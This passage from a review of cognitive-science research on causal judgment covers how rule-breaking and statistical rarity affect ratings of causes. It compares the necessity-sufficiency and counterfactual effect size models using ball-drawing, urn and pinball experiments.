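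Half of the participants in each group read that the balls were mechanical objects. The other half read that people were controlling the balls, and saw them with faces. The second version made the collision seem more intentional, but the researchers found no reliable difference in which cause people chose. They regard this as strong evidence for the counterfactual explanation. I think the evidence is weaker, because the faces didn't raise ratings of how responsible the ball was, so they may not have changed what the blame and responsibility views use to explain the effect. The study was also too small to rule out a sizeable difference between the two halves.

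When Henne and colleagues adjusted for how responsible participants thought the ball was, the effect of unusualness was no longer statistically significant. This doesn't show that responsibility explained the effect. The estimated effect grew from 3.85 to 5.00 on the scale of their model, but its standard error rose from 1.05 to 3.85, so the estimate became too imprecise to support much of a conclusion. Participants also rated the paddle as more responsible when its failure to move was unusual, although nobody was controlling it. They may sometimes use "responsible" to mean "causal". If so, a link between the two ratings wouldn't show which one drives the other.

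### What the agent knew

Samland and Waldmann found in 2016 that people did not rate someone who broke a rule unknowingly as more of a cause than someone who followed it. They took this as evidence against the counterfactual explanation, since the person had violated the norm whether or not they knew about it. The result makes sense if participants were judging whom to hold accountable.

Kirfel and Phillips compared how knowing and unknowing norm violations affect causal and other judgments. In one story, a captain in a storm saves his ship by throwing cargo overboard with stowaways hidden inside. Participants read either that he knew about the stowaways or that he didn't, and judged whether the storm had forced him to throw the cargo overboard. Across the 18 effects that Kirfel and Phillips managed to reproduce, five of them about causation, knowing violations changed judgments by an average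 of 1.25 standard deviations and unknowing violations by 0.44.

Participants also rated how relevant it was to consider what the agent could have done differently. Knowing violations raised this rating by 1.12 standard deviations and unknowing ones by 0.36. Kominsky and Phillips had reported the same pattern for causal judgments in 2019. They suggested that people judge how normal an action is in light of what the agent knew, so that a professor who didn't know the rule about pens did nothing abnormal from his own point of view.

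This preserves the counterfactual explanation but requires an extra assumption. The evidence for that assumption isn't decisive, because Sytsma argues that moral judgments affect which alternatives people think are relevant. If he is right, the relevance ratings could result from blame.

The effect of ignorance is also hard for the bias view to explain. Someone looking for an excuse to blame the captain should play down his ignorance, but participants paid close attention to it. Lara Kirfel and David Lagnado found in 2021 that an unusual action didn't get a higher causal rating if the person didn't know that other people typically act differently. This complicates the responsibility view, because it isn't clear why ignorance of a statistical norm should reduce someone's responsibility when no rule is involved.

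### Pointless rules

Güver and Kneer looked for rules unrelated to the outcome. In their story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, launches coloured powder over the crowd. Neither knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are injured.

One version of the story mentions no rule for Mark to break. In the others, he breaks a ban on smoking, breaks a ban on going topless, or does not follow a request to wear a green cap so that the festival can set a world record. In the first experiment, 195 people each read one version. In the second, 287 people each read the version without a rule along with one of the others. The table gives the change in Mark's causal rating from the version without a rule, in standard deviations.

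| Rule that Mark breaks | Different people read each version | Same people read both versions |
|---|---|---|
| No smoking | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| No going topless | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| Wear a green cap | 0.45 | −0.04 |

All three effects in the first column are statistically significant, but only the smoking ban has a significant effect in the second. Güver and Kneer conclude that people have an automatic urge to blame Mark, which they correct once they see that the cap is the only difference. This is a problem for the responsibility view, on which Mark's decision not to wear the cap shouldn't matter. It is also a problem for the counterfactual explanation, since the powder would have caught fire whether or not Mark wore the cap.

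Seeing the versions side by side may also push people to give consistent answers just for the sake of consistency. The first experiment also excluded 36% of its recruits. A defender of the counterfactual explanation could say that breaking any rule makes people imagine Mark behaving differently in general, including not smoking, but that doesn't follow from the idea that a factor's own normality is what matters. The ambiguity view easily fits the result because it doesn't require people's judgments about accountability to be sensible, but this also makes it hard to test.

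### Explanations that can hold together

The bias and responsibility views disagree about whether people make a mistake, so they can't both be right about the same judgment. Either could be right alongside the counterfactual explanation, and Icard and colleagues allow that several processes may be at work. In their experiments with conjunctive stories, breaking a rule raised ratings about twice as much as being unusual did. This fits with blame adding to an effect that both kinds of norm share, although the two experiments used different stories.

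I think a mixture of this kind fits the data best. Blame can't plausibly explain the results for dice, coloured balls and paddles, or the fall in ratings when either ball is enough to win. The green cap is good evidence that blame contributes to first reactions to people who break rules. The smoking ban still mattered when participants compared the versions directly, so a passing urge to blame probably doesn't fully explain its effect. The rest of the effect could come from imagining Mark without his cigarette or from a considered view that he was responsible, and these experiments can't separate the two.

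This affects which results should count for or against a theory of imagined alternatives. The casino game is a better test than the pen story, because when a story involves a rule-breaker, blame might have produced part of the pattern that the theory fits.

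## The necessity-sufficiency model

The necessity-sufficiency model turns the counterfactual explanation into a formula for how strongly a factor should count as a cause. In the model, people imagine normal alternatives more often than abnormal ones and check what happens to the outcome each time. The model led Icard and colleagues to predict abnormal deflation.

Icard and Knobe first proposed the necessity-sufficiency model in *Causality, Normality, and Sampling Propensity* (2016) to explain abnormal inflation, supersession and the absence of supersession in disjunctive structures. They described abnormal inflation as occurring whenever an outcome depends on a factor, but their formula already implied the opposite effect when either factor alone is enough to produce the outcome.

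### Which alternatives people imagine

Events could have gone differently in more ways than anyone could consider. The lightning could have struck another tree, or the wood could have been wet. Icard and Knobe suggest that people imagine only a few of these alternatives, which they draw at random. A sampling propensity is the probability that a person imagining alternatives gives a variable a certain value. If someone thinking about the ball game imagines a green ball one time in ten, their sampling propensity for green is 0.1.

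Statisticians usually want their samples to reflect what is likely. Icard and Knobe hypothesize that the possibilities people sample also lean towards what is good or right. Someone watching a person struggle with a difficult puzzle will probably think of the clever moves she could have made, even without expecting her to find them. Someone who believes that the police almost never respect a defendant's rights may still imagine them doing so, because they should have.

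If this is right, sampling propensity follows normality, which combines what usually happens with what ought to happen. The ball game has no rules about what anyone ought to draw, so the simplest assumption is that the sampling propensities equal the chances. Then p and a keep their values but now stand for how often a person imagines each factor occurring. In the pen story, p for the professor should be lower than how often professors really take pens, because people also imagine him obeying the rule. Nobody knows how much lower it should be. Icard and colleagues assume only that the propensity rises with normality, so for stories about rules the model predicts the direction of an effect but not its size.

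### The algorithm

Someone judging whether C caused E goes through these steps:

1. Imagine whether C occurs. It does so with probability p.
2. If C does not occur, keep the other factor A as it actually was and work out whether E happens. The round is a success if E does not happen.
3. If C does occur, imagine A afresh, so that it occurs with probability a, and work out whether E happens. The round is a success if it does.
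4. Repeat this several times. The strength of C is the share of rounds that were successes.

Step 2 tests whether C was necessary for the outcome, and step 3 tests whether it was sufficient. The necessity strength of C is the probability that step 2 ends in success, and the sufficiency strength is the same probability for step 3. Over many rounds, the average settles on

strength of C = (1 − p) × necessity strength + p × sufficiency strength.

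The model redraws A only when it tests sufficiency. Icard and colleagues base this on earlier work by Woodward, who argued that a factor's necessity can depend on the actual circumstances without weakening it much as a cause, but that its sufficiency should hold across a wider range of circumstances. For example, a spark that sets fire to a room full of gas is a weaker cause because it would have been harmless in almost any other room.

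The average only settles down after many rounds, but Gill, Kominsky and colleagues (2022), in *An interaction effect of norm violations on causal judgment*, assume that people typically do only a few. Each round is either a success or a failure, so someone who stopped after one would judge that C was fully the cause or not the cause at all. This would fit the casino game, where participants tended to split between high and low ratings. But people would also split if they understood the question in different ways, so the split is only weak evidence for sampling.

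### Deriving the four effects

In a conjunctive structure, the outcome never happens without C, so the necessity strength is 1. When C does occur, the outcome depends on whether A occurs too, so the sufficiency strength is a. The strength of C is therefore (1 − p) + pa, which is the same as

1 − p(1 − a).

In a disjunctive structure where both factors occurred, taking C away changes nothing, because A is still there. The necessity strength is 0. C is always enough to produce the outcome, so the sufficiency strength is 1, and the strength of C is simply

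p.

The table shows what would happen in the ball game if a person went through 100 rounds for each ball and every event came up exactly as often as its probability implies.

| Ball and rule | Rounds without the ball | Successes (necessity) | Rounds with the ball | Successes (sufficiency) | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green, both colours needed | 90 | 90 | 10 | 4 | 0.94 |
| Blue, both colours needed | 60 | 60 | 40 | 4 | 0.64 |
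| Green, either colour enough | 90 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Blue, either colour enough | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0.40 |

The rarer green ball is the stronger cause when the player needs both colours, and the weaker one when either is enough.

In a conjunctive structure, C always passes the necessity test but sometimes fails the sufficiency test, unless A is certain. The less often people imagine C occurring, the more often they test its necessity instead of its sufficiency, so C's causal strength is higher when C is rarer, which is abnormal inflation. If A is certain, C passes both tests every time, and its strength is 1 however common it is.

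Supersession depends entirely on the sufficiency test. When A is unlikely, C is less likely to be sufficient, so C's strength falls. In the coin and dice experiment, the coin has p = 0.5, and the dice roll has a probability of either 35/36 or 1/36. If sampling propensities match these chances, the coin's strength falls from 0.99 with the likely roll to 0.51 with the unlikely one. Participants' ratings, rescaled to 0–1, fell from 0.70 to 0.31. The model's values are too high, but the size of the drop is about right.

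Abnormal deflation comes from the same weighting as abnormal inflation. In a disjunctive structure, C always fails the necessity test, so the more often people run that test, the weaker a cause C seems. The normality of A has no effect, because the formula doesn't include a.

That last result depends on holding A at its actual value in the necessity test. If people redrew A there as well, removing C would sometimes prevent the outcome, and the strength of C in a disjunctive structure would be 1 − a(1 − p). Green would then be a stronger cause when blue was rarer, which is the reverse supersession that Morris and colleagues found. The conjunctive formula wouldn't change. This small change to the algorithm correctly predicts the direction of an effect that the original version rules out, although Icard and colleagues had good reason to rule it out, given the null results they had.

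Psychologists already had several formulas for causal strength, but none predicts all these effects. One subtracts the chance of the outcome without C from its chance with C. The result is a in a conjunctive structure and 1 − a in a disjunctive one, so it doesn't depend on how normal C is. Another subtracts the overall chance of the outcome from its chance with C. This predicts abnormal inflation and supersession when both factors are necessary, but when either is enough it gives the rare factor the higher score, whereas people judge the common factor more causal. Icard and colleagues found no existing measure that matched more than two of the three effects already known, and none that predicted abnormal deflation.

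### Where the formula fits badly

The model does less well on the relative sizes of the effects. If people imagine C more often by some amount, its strength rises by that amount in a disjunctive structure but falls by only 1 − a times that amount in a conjunctive one. The model therefore predicts that abnormal deflation is at least as large as abnormal inflation. In the experiments with rule-breakers, deflation was less than half as large as inflation, and in those with statistical norms it was no larger.

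Blame could explain the results for the rule-breakers, since it should add to inflation and work against deflation, but it can't explain the results of the ball game. When Joe needed both colours, the probability of the other ball mattered about three times as much as the probability of the green ball did when either colour was enough. In the model, the first effect can never be larger than the second. Assuming that people exaggerate or play down the probabilities doesn't help, because that would change both effects in the same way.

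A defender could say that people turn strengths into ratings differently in the two structures. Icard and colleagues also claim to predict only whether a change in normality raises or lowers a causal rating, and the model does this well, apart from the small reverse supersession effect.

### Cases the model leaves open

Icard and colleagues deliberately don't commit to a general definition of either test. The simplest sufficiency test is the one above, in which C occurs and everything else is redrawn. Konuk and colleagues describe a different test, in which people consider only alternatives where neither C nor the outcome occurred and ask whether adding C would bring about the outcome.

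In the ball game, that means taking players who drew black from the first box and lost, and swapping the black ball for a green one. If a player needs both colours, 40% of these players would now win, because they hold a blue ball. If either colour is enough, they would all win. These are the same sufficiency strengths as before. The two tests differ when something else can produce the outcome without C, such as a jackpot that pays out whatever the player draws. Redrawing everything counts jackpot wins towards the green ball's sufficiency, but swapping the ball for players who lost does not.

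Necessity raises the harder question of what to hold fixed. With two factors, it seems natural to keep the other one as it was. But suppose an assassin poisons someone while a second assassin stands ready to do so if the first doesn't. If people hold only the second assassin's readiness fixed, the first poisoning was not necessary, because the victim would have died anyway. If they also hold fixed that the second assassin did nothing, the first poisoning was necessary. Icard and colleagues say they would need a fuller theory to handle cases like this. They suggest the model could cover factors that prevent an outcome by reversing what counts as a success, but they haven't tested this.

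### Three hypotheses in one formula

Icard and colleagues describe the model as a combination of three hypotheses:

- Causal judgments depend on both necessity and sufficiency.
- People make these judgments by randomly sampling alternatives.
- The probability of sampling an alternative follows its normality.

Each of these could be true even if the others were false. People might weigh necessity against sufficiency according to how normal C was, without repeatedly imagining alternatives. Icard and colleagues point out that the formula would still hold if p and a measured normality rather than sampling propensities. Or people might sample alternatives but score them differently, as in Quillien's counterfactual effect size model.

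Ratings that fit the formula therefore don't show that people sample counterfactuals, as Icard and colleagues acknowledge. Their experiments tested the pattern of judgments, and they describe the sampling process as the inspiration for the formula. Evidence that people sample has to come from studies of what they imagine.

### What comes to mind

Earlier research had found that when people read a story and suggest how it could have gone differently, they tend to mention possibilities they regard as common or good. Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe studied how the two combine more directly in *Normality: Part descriptive, part prescriptive* (2017). They asked people what amount of something would be normal, such as hours of television in a day. The answers tended to fall between what people thought was average and what they thought was ideal.

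This concerns what people call normal, whereas sampling propensity concerns what they think of. In *What Comes to Mind?*, Bear and colleagues (2020) asked people for the first amount they thought of, and again found that their answers combined the average and the ideal. In two further experiments, they controlled what participants learned about how common and how good different amounts were. The amounts that came to mind roughly followed the distribution given by multiplying the two. This is close to what the model needs, and it suggests a formula for the blend that Icard and colleagues left unspecified.

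However, the participants in these experiments were thinking of amounts for no particular purpose. They were not judging a cause, as people do when they try to work out why there are no pens left by imagining whether a professor takes one.

In a study by Phillips, Luguri and Knobe, participants thought it more relevant to consider what an agent could have done instead when the agent had acted wrongly, and differences in these relevance ratings helped explain differences in causal ratings. The researchers then made alternatives seem more or less relevant without changing how moral the action was, and causal judgments changed too. This is better evidence that relevance affects causal judgments than a correlation between the ratings.

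But their final study suggested that people's judgments depend on whether they regard an alternative as relevant, not on whether they consider it. In the algorithm, an alternative affects the judgment because a person imagines it, without a further step of deciding whether it is relevant. Getting someone to think of an alternative once may not change how often they would imagine it on their own. Or people may weight alternatives by relevance directly, in which case the sampling hypothesis is wrong but the formula is roughly right.

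Kominsky and Phillips also manipulated the relevance of alternatives and found similar effects on causal judgments about people and about the objects they use. In another experiment, the link between relevance and causal ratings depended on the causal structure, as the model requires. Considering the possibility that Billy stayed away should raise his causal rating when it takes two people to set off the motion detector, and lower it when one is enough.

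### What the alternative is

In the ball game, the only alternative to drawing green is drawing black, but actions in stories rarely have only one alternative. Houlihan, Xiao and Phillips (2024), in *Contextual dependence of the Knobe effect*, varied what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. The Knobe effect is the finding that people judge harmful side effects of an action differently from helpful ones. Knobe first showed it in judgments of whether a side effect was intentional. In causal judgments, people usually see an agent as more of a cause of a harmful side effect than of a helpful one.

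Houlihan and colleagues wrote eight stories in which someone chooses between two actions for selfish reasons, knowing that the choice will have a side effect but not caring about it. In one, the side effect is that Rowena's group catches or misses the bus home. Each story had eight versions, which varied whether the side effect was good or bad, whether the action broke a norm, and whether the good or the bad side effect would have followed if the agent had not acted. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the agent caused the side effect.

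When doing nothing would have led to the good outcome, people who broke a norm and did harm got higher causal ratings, which is the usual effect. When doing nothing would have led to the bad outcome, the effect reversed in some versions, and people who followed the norm and did good got the higher ratings.

Houlihan and colleagues say the pattern doesn't depend only on whether the side effect matched the one that would have happened anyway, so it can't be fully explained by a necessity test, which counts an agent as necessary for an outcome they changed. They also asked how likely the side effect would have been if a similarly competent person, a random person or nobody had been in the agent's place, and found that the answers interacted with causal ratings in complex ways.

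The paper is a short report on ongoing work and includes no statistical tests, so it doesn't establish which of these alternatives people use. But it suggests that "C does not occur" describes what people imagine too vaguely. Someone applying the necessity-sufficiency model to an action has to decide what replaces the action, and the ratings may depend on that decision.

### When both factors break a norm

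Gill and colleagues, including Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, noticed an unintended consequence of the conjunctive formula. If C is abnormal, people mostly test its necessity, and the normality of A is irrelevant to that test. So supersession should be weaker when both A and C are abnormal. The formula also implies that abnormal inflation should be stronger when A is abnormal.

Suppose C and A each have either a high or a low sampling propensity. Making C abnormal raises its strength by the difference between C's two values, multiplied by 1 − a. This inflation is larger when A is abnormal, and the gap equals the difference between C's two values multiplied by the difference between A's. Both differences are positive, so the model always predicts a gap, but it may be small. If C's values are 0.95 and 0.65 and A's are 0.35 and 0.05, the gap is only 0.09.

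To detect such a small effect, Gill and colleagues used far more participants than earlier studies had. In the first experiment, 1,000 people each read one version of one of five stories about Sam and Brook. The stories were conjunctive, meaning that the problem occurred only if both of them acted. In one story, the library has two copies of a new book. Sam and Brook each take one, and a third reader finds none left. Depending on the version, Sam, Brook, both or neither are barred from borrowing because of late fees, and anyone who is barred takes the book in secret. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that Sam caused the problem.

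In the second experiment, 3,000 people read about parts that work as they should or malfunction. In one story, a machine buzzes if a red wire and a black wire both touch the battery, and each wire may or may not be supposed to touch it. The table gives the size of each effect in points on the seven-point scale.

| Effect on the factor's causal rating | People breaking rules | Parts malfunctioning |
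|---|---|---|
| Abnormal inflation when the other factor is normal | 2.30 | 0.98 |
| Abnormal inflation when the other factor is abnormal | 2.75 | 1.55 |
| Supersession when the factor is normal | 0.88 | 1.49 |
| Supersession when the factor is abnormal | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Both gaps are in the predicted direction and statistically significant (p = 0.019 in the first experiment and p < 0.001 in the second). The model also predicts that the gap, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least the average inflation multiplied by the average supersession. Converted to the seven-point scale, this minimum is about 0.28 points for the first experiment and 0.25 for the second. The observed gaps, 0.45 and 0.57, are both larger.

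This result supports the model, because the researchers registered the prediction in advance and had no other reason to expect the effect. It is also further evidence that factors don't share a fixed amount of causation. Sam's rule-breaking adds most to Sam's own rating when Brook has broken a rule too. If the two shared a fixed amount of causation, it would also lower Brook's rating most in that case, but supersession is weaker when both break rules.

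Three things weaken the support. The researchers excluded 383 people from the first experiment and 2,060 from the second, about 41% of those who took part, mostly for failing a check question or sharing an internet address. The pattern also resembles a ceiling effect. Ratings of Sam averaged about 5.5 out of 7 when he broke a rule, so there may have been less room for Brook's behaviour to change them. Finally, the experiments varied whether someone broke a norm but not how serious the violation was, so they can't show whether ratings change smoothly, as the formula implies.

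The casino game does have many levels of normality, so Gill and colleagues looked for the same pattern in its data and found none. They also looked only at cases where each ball had a probability of 10% or 90%, where the model predicts the largest effect. When blue is rare, a rare green ball should be a stronger cause than a common one by 0.72 (0.91 against 0.19). When blue is common, the difference should be only 0.08 (0.99 against 0.91). They still found no significant effect, although only 212 ratings met the conditions.

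Gill and colleagues suggest that the pattern may hold only for prescriptive norms, or that people who receive exact probabilities treat the task as a mathematical puzzle instead of using their ordinary idea of a cause. The second suggestion would explain the result without counting against the model, but it would also make the casino game weaker evidence for the effects that the model predicts correctly. Testing statistical norms with stories would be difficult because their effects are less than half as large as the effect of rule-breaking, which the researchers estimate takes about 1,500 people to detect reliably.

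### Ranking worlds instead of sampling them

Normality can also affect causal judgment without any sampling. In *Graded Causation and Defaults*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2015) rank worlds, which are complete descriptions of how things might have gone, by how normal they are, and allow that some can't be compared. To show that a factor was a cause, one has to find a witness, which is a world at least as normal as the actual one where changing the factor removes the outcome. The more normal a factor's best witness is, the better a cause it is. In the pen story, the witness for the professor is a world where he takes no pen and the assistant takes hers, so nobody breaks the rule. The witness for the assistant is a world where she takes no pen and the professor still takes one he shouldn't. The professor is therefore the better cause. This agrees with the necessity-sufficiency model but involves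 no probabilities, averaging or test of sufficiency. The ranking compares causes within one story, so it doesn't predict how ratings change between versions. Gill and colleagues show that adding numerical degrees of normality would make it compatible with their results, but only if the numbers stand in the right relation. Disjunctive structures are a bigger difficulty. If two people walk in and either could have set off the detector alone, the witness for each is the world where neither came in. Both therefore get the same grade, whereas people give the one who was allowed to be there a higher rating.

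## The counterfactual effect size model

Quillien's counterfactual effect size model, published in 2020, can distinguish between the two people who set off the motion detector, which a ranking of worlds cannot. In this model, as in the necessity-sufficiency model, people imagine likely alternatives more often than unlikely ones. They then estimate how much the outcome changes, on average, when the factor changes, much as a scientist measures the size of an effect in an experiment. In the necessity-sufficiency model, people instead test necessity and sufficiency separately.

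### The algorithm

Someone judging how strongly C caused E goes through these steps:

1. Imagine a possible world by drawing a value for every exogenous variable according to its prior probability, and work out the rest from the equations.
2. Make a twin of that world. Set C to a new, randomly drawn value by intervention, and work out E again.
3. Divide the change in E between the two worlds by the change in C.
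4. Repeat this many times and take the average.
5. Multiply the average by the standard deviation of C and divide it by the standard deviation of E.

Step 3 would divide by zero if C had the same value in both worlds, so only pairs where C differs count. A pair tests sufficiency when C goes from 0 to 1 and necessity when C goes from 1 to 0. The model redraws the other factor in both cases, whereas the necessity-sufficiency model keeps it fixed when testing necessity.

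In the ball game where the player needs both colours, swapping the first ball changes the result only if the second ball is blue. So the average change is 0.4 for the green ball and, by the same reasoning, 0.1 for the blue one.

The standard deviation in step 5 measures how widely a variable's values spread around their average. For an event with probability q it is √(q(1 − q)), which is largest when q is 0.5 and zero when the event is certain. Scientists standardise effects this way to remove units, so that the effect of temperature on a harvest is the same in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Whether a ball is green has no units, but the model still needs step 5 to explain abnormal inflation, because the average change in a conjunctive structure is a, which doesn't depend on how likely C is.

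### From average change to correlation

In many situations, the five steps simplify to a correlation, which measures how closely two variables go together on a scale from −1 to 1. If nothing affects both C and E, and E doesn't affect C, the steps give exactly the correlation between C and E across the imagined worlds. The average in step 4 is the chance of E when C is set to 1, minus its chance when C is set to 0. Under these conditions, observing C gives the same two chances as setting it, so their difference is the slope of the best straight line for predicting E from C. Multiplying that slope by the standard deviation of C divided by that of E gives the correlation.

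With a common cause, the shortcut fails. A flash of lightning correlates strongly with thunder but has a causal strength of zero.

For events that either happen or don't, O'Neill, Quillien and Henne (2022), in *A Counterfactual Model of Causal Judgments in Double Prevention*, write out the correlation. In the notation used here, it is

strength of C = [P(E given C) − P(E given not C)] × √(p(1 − p)) / √(P(E)(1 − P(E))).

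In a conjunctive structure, the chance of E is a if C occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the overall chance of E is pa. The strength is therefore a√(p(1 − p)) / √(pa(1 − pa)). Moving the a inside the square root and cancelling pa leaves

√( a(1 − p) / (1 − pa) ).

The same substitution for a disjunctive structure gives

√( p(1 − a) / (p + a − pa) ).

The first formula rises when C gets rarer (abnormal inflation) and falls when A gets rarer (supersession). The second falls when C gets rarer (abnormal deflation) and rises when A gets rarer (reverse supersession). Morris and colleagues found reverse supersession in the casino game, and the necessity-sufficiency model rules it out.

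The conjunctive formula also fits people's ratings in that game when a draw was certain. If blue is certain, the strength of green is 1 however common green is, and if green is certain, its strength is 0 however common blue is. People's ratings likewise stopped depending on one ball's probability once the other ball was certain. In the necessity-sufficiency model, however, the strength of a certain green ball equals a, the probability of blue, so blue's probability should matter most in that case. Quillien's formula also falls most steeply near certainty. If blue has a probability of 0.5, the strength of green falls from 0.69 to 0.30 as green's probability goes from 10% to 90%, and then from 0.30 to 0 as it goes from 90% to 100%.

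### Staying close to what happened

So far, the imagined worlds do not depend on the round the player actually played. Most rounds of the ball game end with two black balls, but it seems odd to treat that as the natural alternative for someone who drew green and blue. Quillien and Lucas therefore added a rule from a model that Lucas and Charles Kemp developed in 2015 to predict how people answer questions such as "If she had drawn a black ball, would she have lost?"

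The rule has one parameter, the stability s. For each exogenous variable, an imagined alternative keeps the actual value with probability s, and otherwise draws a value from the prior distribution. An event with prior probability p therefore has a sampling propensity of s + (1 − s)p if it happened and (1 − s)p if it didn't. When s is 0, people sample from the prior and ignore what happened, and when s is 1, they imagine only what happened. With s = 0.5, someone thinking about a player who drew green would imagine green 55% of the time, although only one ball in ten is green.

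The value of s that best fits the experiments described below is 0.73. Lucas and Kemp had found 0.53 for their own data and 0.77 for an earlier data set. When s is 0.73, the sampling propensity is 0.757 for green and 0.838 for blue, so about 63% of the imagined rounds match the actual one. The table applies the two formulas to the ball game.

| Ball and rule | Strength at s = 0 | Strength at s = 0.73 |
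|---|---|---|
| Green, both colours needed | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Blue, both colours needed | 0.25 | 0.58 |
| Green, either colour enough | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Blue, either colour enough | 0.88 | 0.46 |

Stability doesn't change which ball is the stronger cause, but it brings the two closer together because people now imagine both draws often.

The stability rule doesn't include moral rules. Quillien and Lucas assume, as Icard and colleagues do, that rules affect causal judgment by changing which alternatives people imagine, but they don't say how rules combine with probability and closeness. They extend the same idea to explain why people tend to see actions as more causal than omissions, and recent events as more causal than early ones. Research suggests that people more readily imagine undoing actions and recent events. If this explains both preferences, they should reverse when either factor is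 enough for the outcome, and other researchers have found that they do.

The model also suggests why an agent's knowledge matters. Suppose a boy breaks a vase by kicking a ball. If he meant to break it, he would have adjusted his aim had the vase stood a little to the left, so his kick and the breakage go together in most alternatives, whereas they often don't if it was an accident. This could explain, without appealing to blame, why people rate ignorant agents as less causal. Quillien and Lucas propose this explanation but did not test it.

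### Nine earlier data sets

Quillien and Lucas first compared the two models on nine earlier studies, including the casino game and a similar experiment with two events. In some of the other studies, participants judged how far a team member was responsible or to blame for the team's result. In another, they rated how much each state that Joe Biden won in 2020 had caused him to win the presidency. For each study, the researchers calculated, at different values of s, the correlation between each model's causal strengths and people's average ratings.

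In the studies of teams, the counterfactual effect size model and a model designed for judgments about teams both did well. The second model is based on whether a person's contribution made the difference this time and how likely it was to do so beforehand. The counterfactual effect size model did slightly better. In one study, its typical error in predicting cases left out of the fitting was 0.17, against 0.25 for the other model, but the gap was smaller in another study, at 0.48 against 0.51.

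Versions of Quillien's model with s = 0 also fit these data reasonably well, so a good fit is only weak evidence for either theory over the other. With only two factors, the models usually agree on the direction of an effect. Quillien and Lucas therefore designed games with more factors, where the predictions differ.

### When no single draw was necessary

The necessity-sufficiency model predicts abnormal inflation only for factors that were necessary for the outcome. If a factor wasn't necessary, its strength is its probability p times its sufficiency, so a common factor should usually be the stronger cause. Quillien's model predicts abnormal inflation whenever the rare factor correlates more strongly with the outcome.

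To separate the two, Quillien and Lucas created a game with four urns of ten balls each. Two urns have one coloured ball each, and the other two have nine. A player draws one ball from each urn and wins with at least three coloured balls. The player in question drew four, so he would still have won if any one of them had not been coloured.

The 37 participants played ten rounds themselves, arranged so that each urn gave coloured balls exactly as often as its contents implied. They then rated from 1 to 9 how much they agreed that the other player won because he drew a coloured ball from a given urn. Ratings averaged 6.45 for rare draws and 5.35 for common ones, a pattern called abnormal inflation.

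Quillien's model gets this right because drawing a coloured ball from a rare urn correlates more strongly with winning than drawing one from a common urn. At s = 0, the correlations are 0.62 and 0.13. A coloured ball from a rare urn raises the chance of winning from 8% to 83%, whereas one from a common urn raises it only from 1% to 17%. The rare urn has the higher correlation at every value of s that the researchers tried, while the necessity-sufficiency model predicts the opposite direction at every value. The sample is small, but the difference is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001).

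### The same urns with different draws

If people imagine alternatives by chance alone, their judgments about a game should depend on the urns and not on which balls the player drew. Two further games tested this prediction.

In the first experiment, a player draws from three urns, where the chance of a coloured ball is 5%, 50% and 95%, and needs two coloured balls to win. In one version he draws three coloured balls, and in the other he draws a black ball from the 95% urn. About 290 people took part in each version, and 191 and 197 of them remained in the main analysis after checks that they understood the rules and the probabilities.

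In the second game, one urn has 95% orange balls, and the other two have 90% and 5% purple balls. The player needs an orange ball and at least one purple ball. After exclusions, 545 people each saw one of two results: the player drew all three coloured balls, or drew a black ball from the 90% purple urn. The table gives people's average ratings of the coloured draws and the strengths from Quillien's model at s = 0.73.

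| Game and draws | Urn rated | Average rating | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two coloured balls needed, three drawn | 5% | 5.52 | 0.33 |
| Two coloured balls needed, three drawn | 50% | 6.52 | 0.46 |
| Two coloured balls needed, three drawn | 95% | 5.12 | 0.19 |
| Two coloured balls needed, black from the 95% urn | 5% | 7.65 | 0.66 |
| Two coloured balls needed, black from the 95% urn | 50% | 6.36 | 0.47 |
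| Orange and purple needed, three drawn | orange, 95% | 7.44 | 0.81 |
| Orange and purple needed, three drawn | purple, 90% | 6.17 | 0.29 |
| Orange and purple needed, three drawn | purple, 5% | 4.11 | 0.08 |
| Orange and purple needed, black from the 90% urn | purple, 5% | 7.57 | 0.81 |
| Orange and purple needed, black from the 90% urn | orange, 95% | 6.95 | 0.23 |

When the player drew three coloured balls in the first game, people chose the 50% urn as the main cause. In many alternatives the 5% urn gives a black ball and the 95% urn a coloured one, so the result depends on the 50% urn. A simple rule that people favour rare events, or common ones, does not easily explain this choice. When the 95% urn gave a black ball, people chose the 5% urn as the main cause, because in nearby alternatives the player needed coloured balls from both of the other urns. The same reversal happened in the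 second game, where the rating of the rare purple ball rose from 4.11 to 7.57 when it was the only purple ball.

A version of the model with s = 0 can't produce either reversal, because the urns didn't change. The reversals also rule out the idea that participants relied only on which urns had been associated with winning in their ten practice rounds. The necessity-sufficiency model can produce the reversals, since the actual result determines whether a draw was necessary. But for the first game, when the player drew three coloured balls, it predicts that the 95% urn is the main cause, whereas people gave that urn the lowest rating.

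In the second game, the necessity-sufficiency model did better than Quillien's, which gets the order right within each version but not across versions. Quillien's model gives the orange ball a strength of 0.23 when the 90% urn failed and the common purple ball 0.29 when all three draws succeeded, but people rated the orange ball higher (6.95 against 6.17). The orange ball was necessary, whereas the purple one wasn't because the player had another purple ball. People seem to have given the orange ball credit for being necessary, as the necessity-sufficiency model does.

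### The flipper that the ball never reached

The last of the four studies used videos of a game like pinball. Three flippers swing back and forth, and each settles in one of two positions before a ball drops. The top flipper sends the ball left or right to one of the two lower flippers, which sends it either into a bucket or off the screen. In every test video the player wins, and participants rate from 1 to 9 whether he won because of the direction the top flipper sent the ball. A flipper's colour shows whether it usually points left, usually points right or is equally likely to point either way.

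For some of the 357 participants, the lower flipper that the ball never reached pointed towards a bucket, so the player would have won whichever way the top flipper sent the ball. For the others it pointed away. The top flipper's average rating was 4.95 in the first case and 7.11 in the second.

The other two predictions concerned probability, and the effects were much smaller. When the unreached flipper pointed away, people gave the top flipper a higher rating if the top flipper's position was unusual (7.24 against 6.98). When the unreached flipper pointed towards a bucket, the probability of the top flipper's position made no difference (4.96 against 4.94). The difference between these two results was only marginally significant (p = 0.05). People also rated the top flipper slightly higher when the unreached flipper usually pointed away from the bucket, whichever way it pointed this time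 (6.10 against 5.91). This last effect was reliable, even though the unreached flipper played no part in the outcome.

The necessity-sufficiency model accounts for the large effect and for inflation when the unreached flipper pointed away. It wrongly predicts abnormal deflation when that flipper pointed towards a bucket, and it gives the flipper's usual position no influence.

### How much the fits establish

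The table shows the correlations between the models and people's average ratings, for the three studies with enough averages to calculate one.

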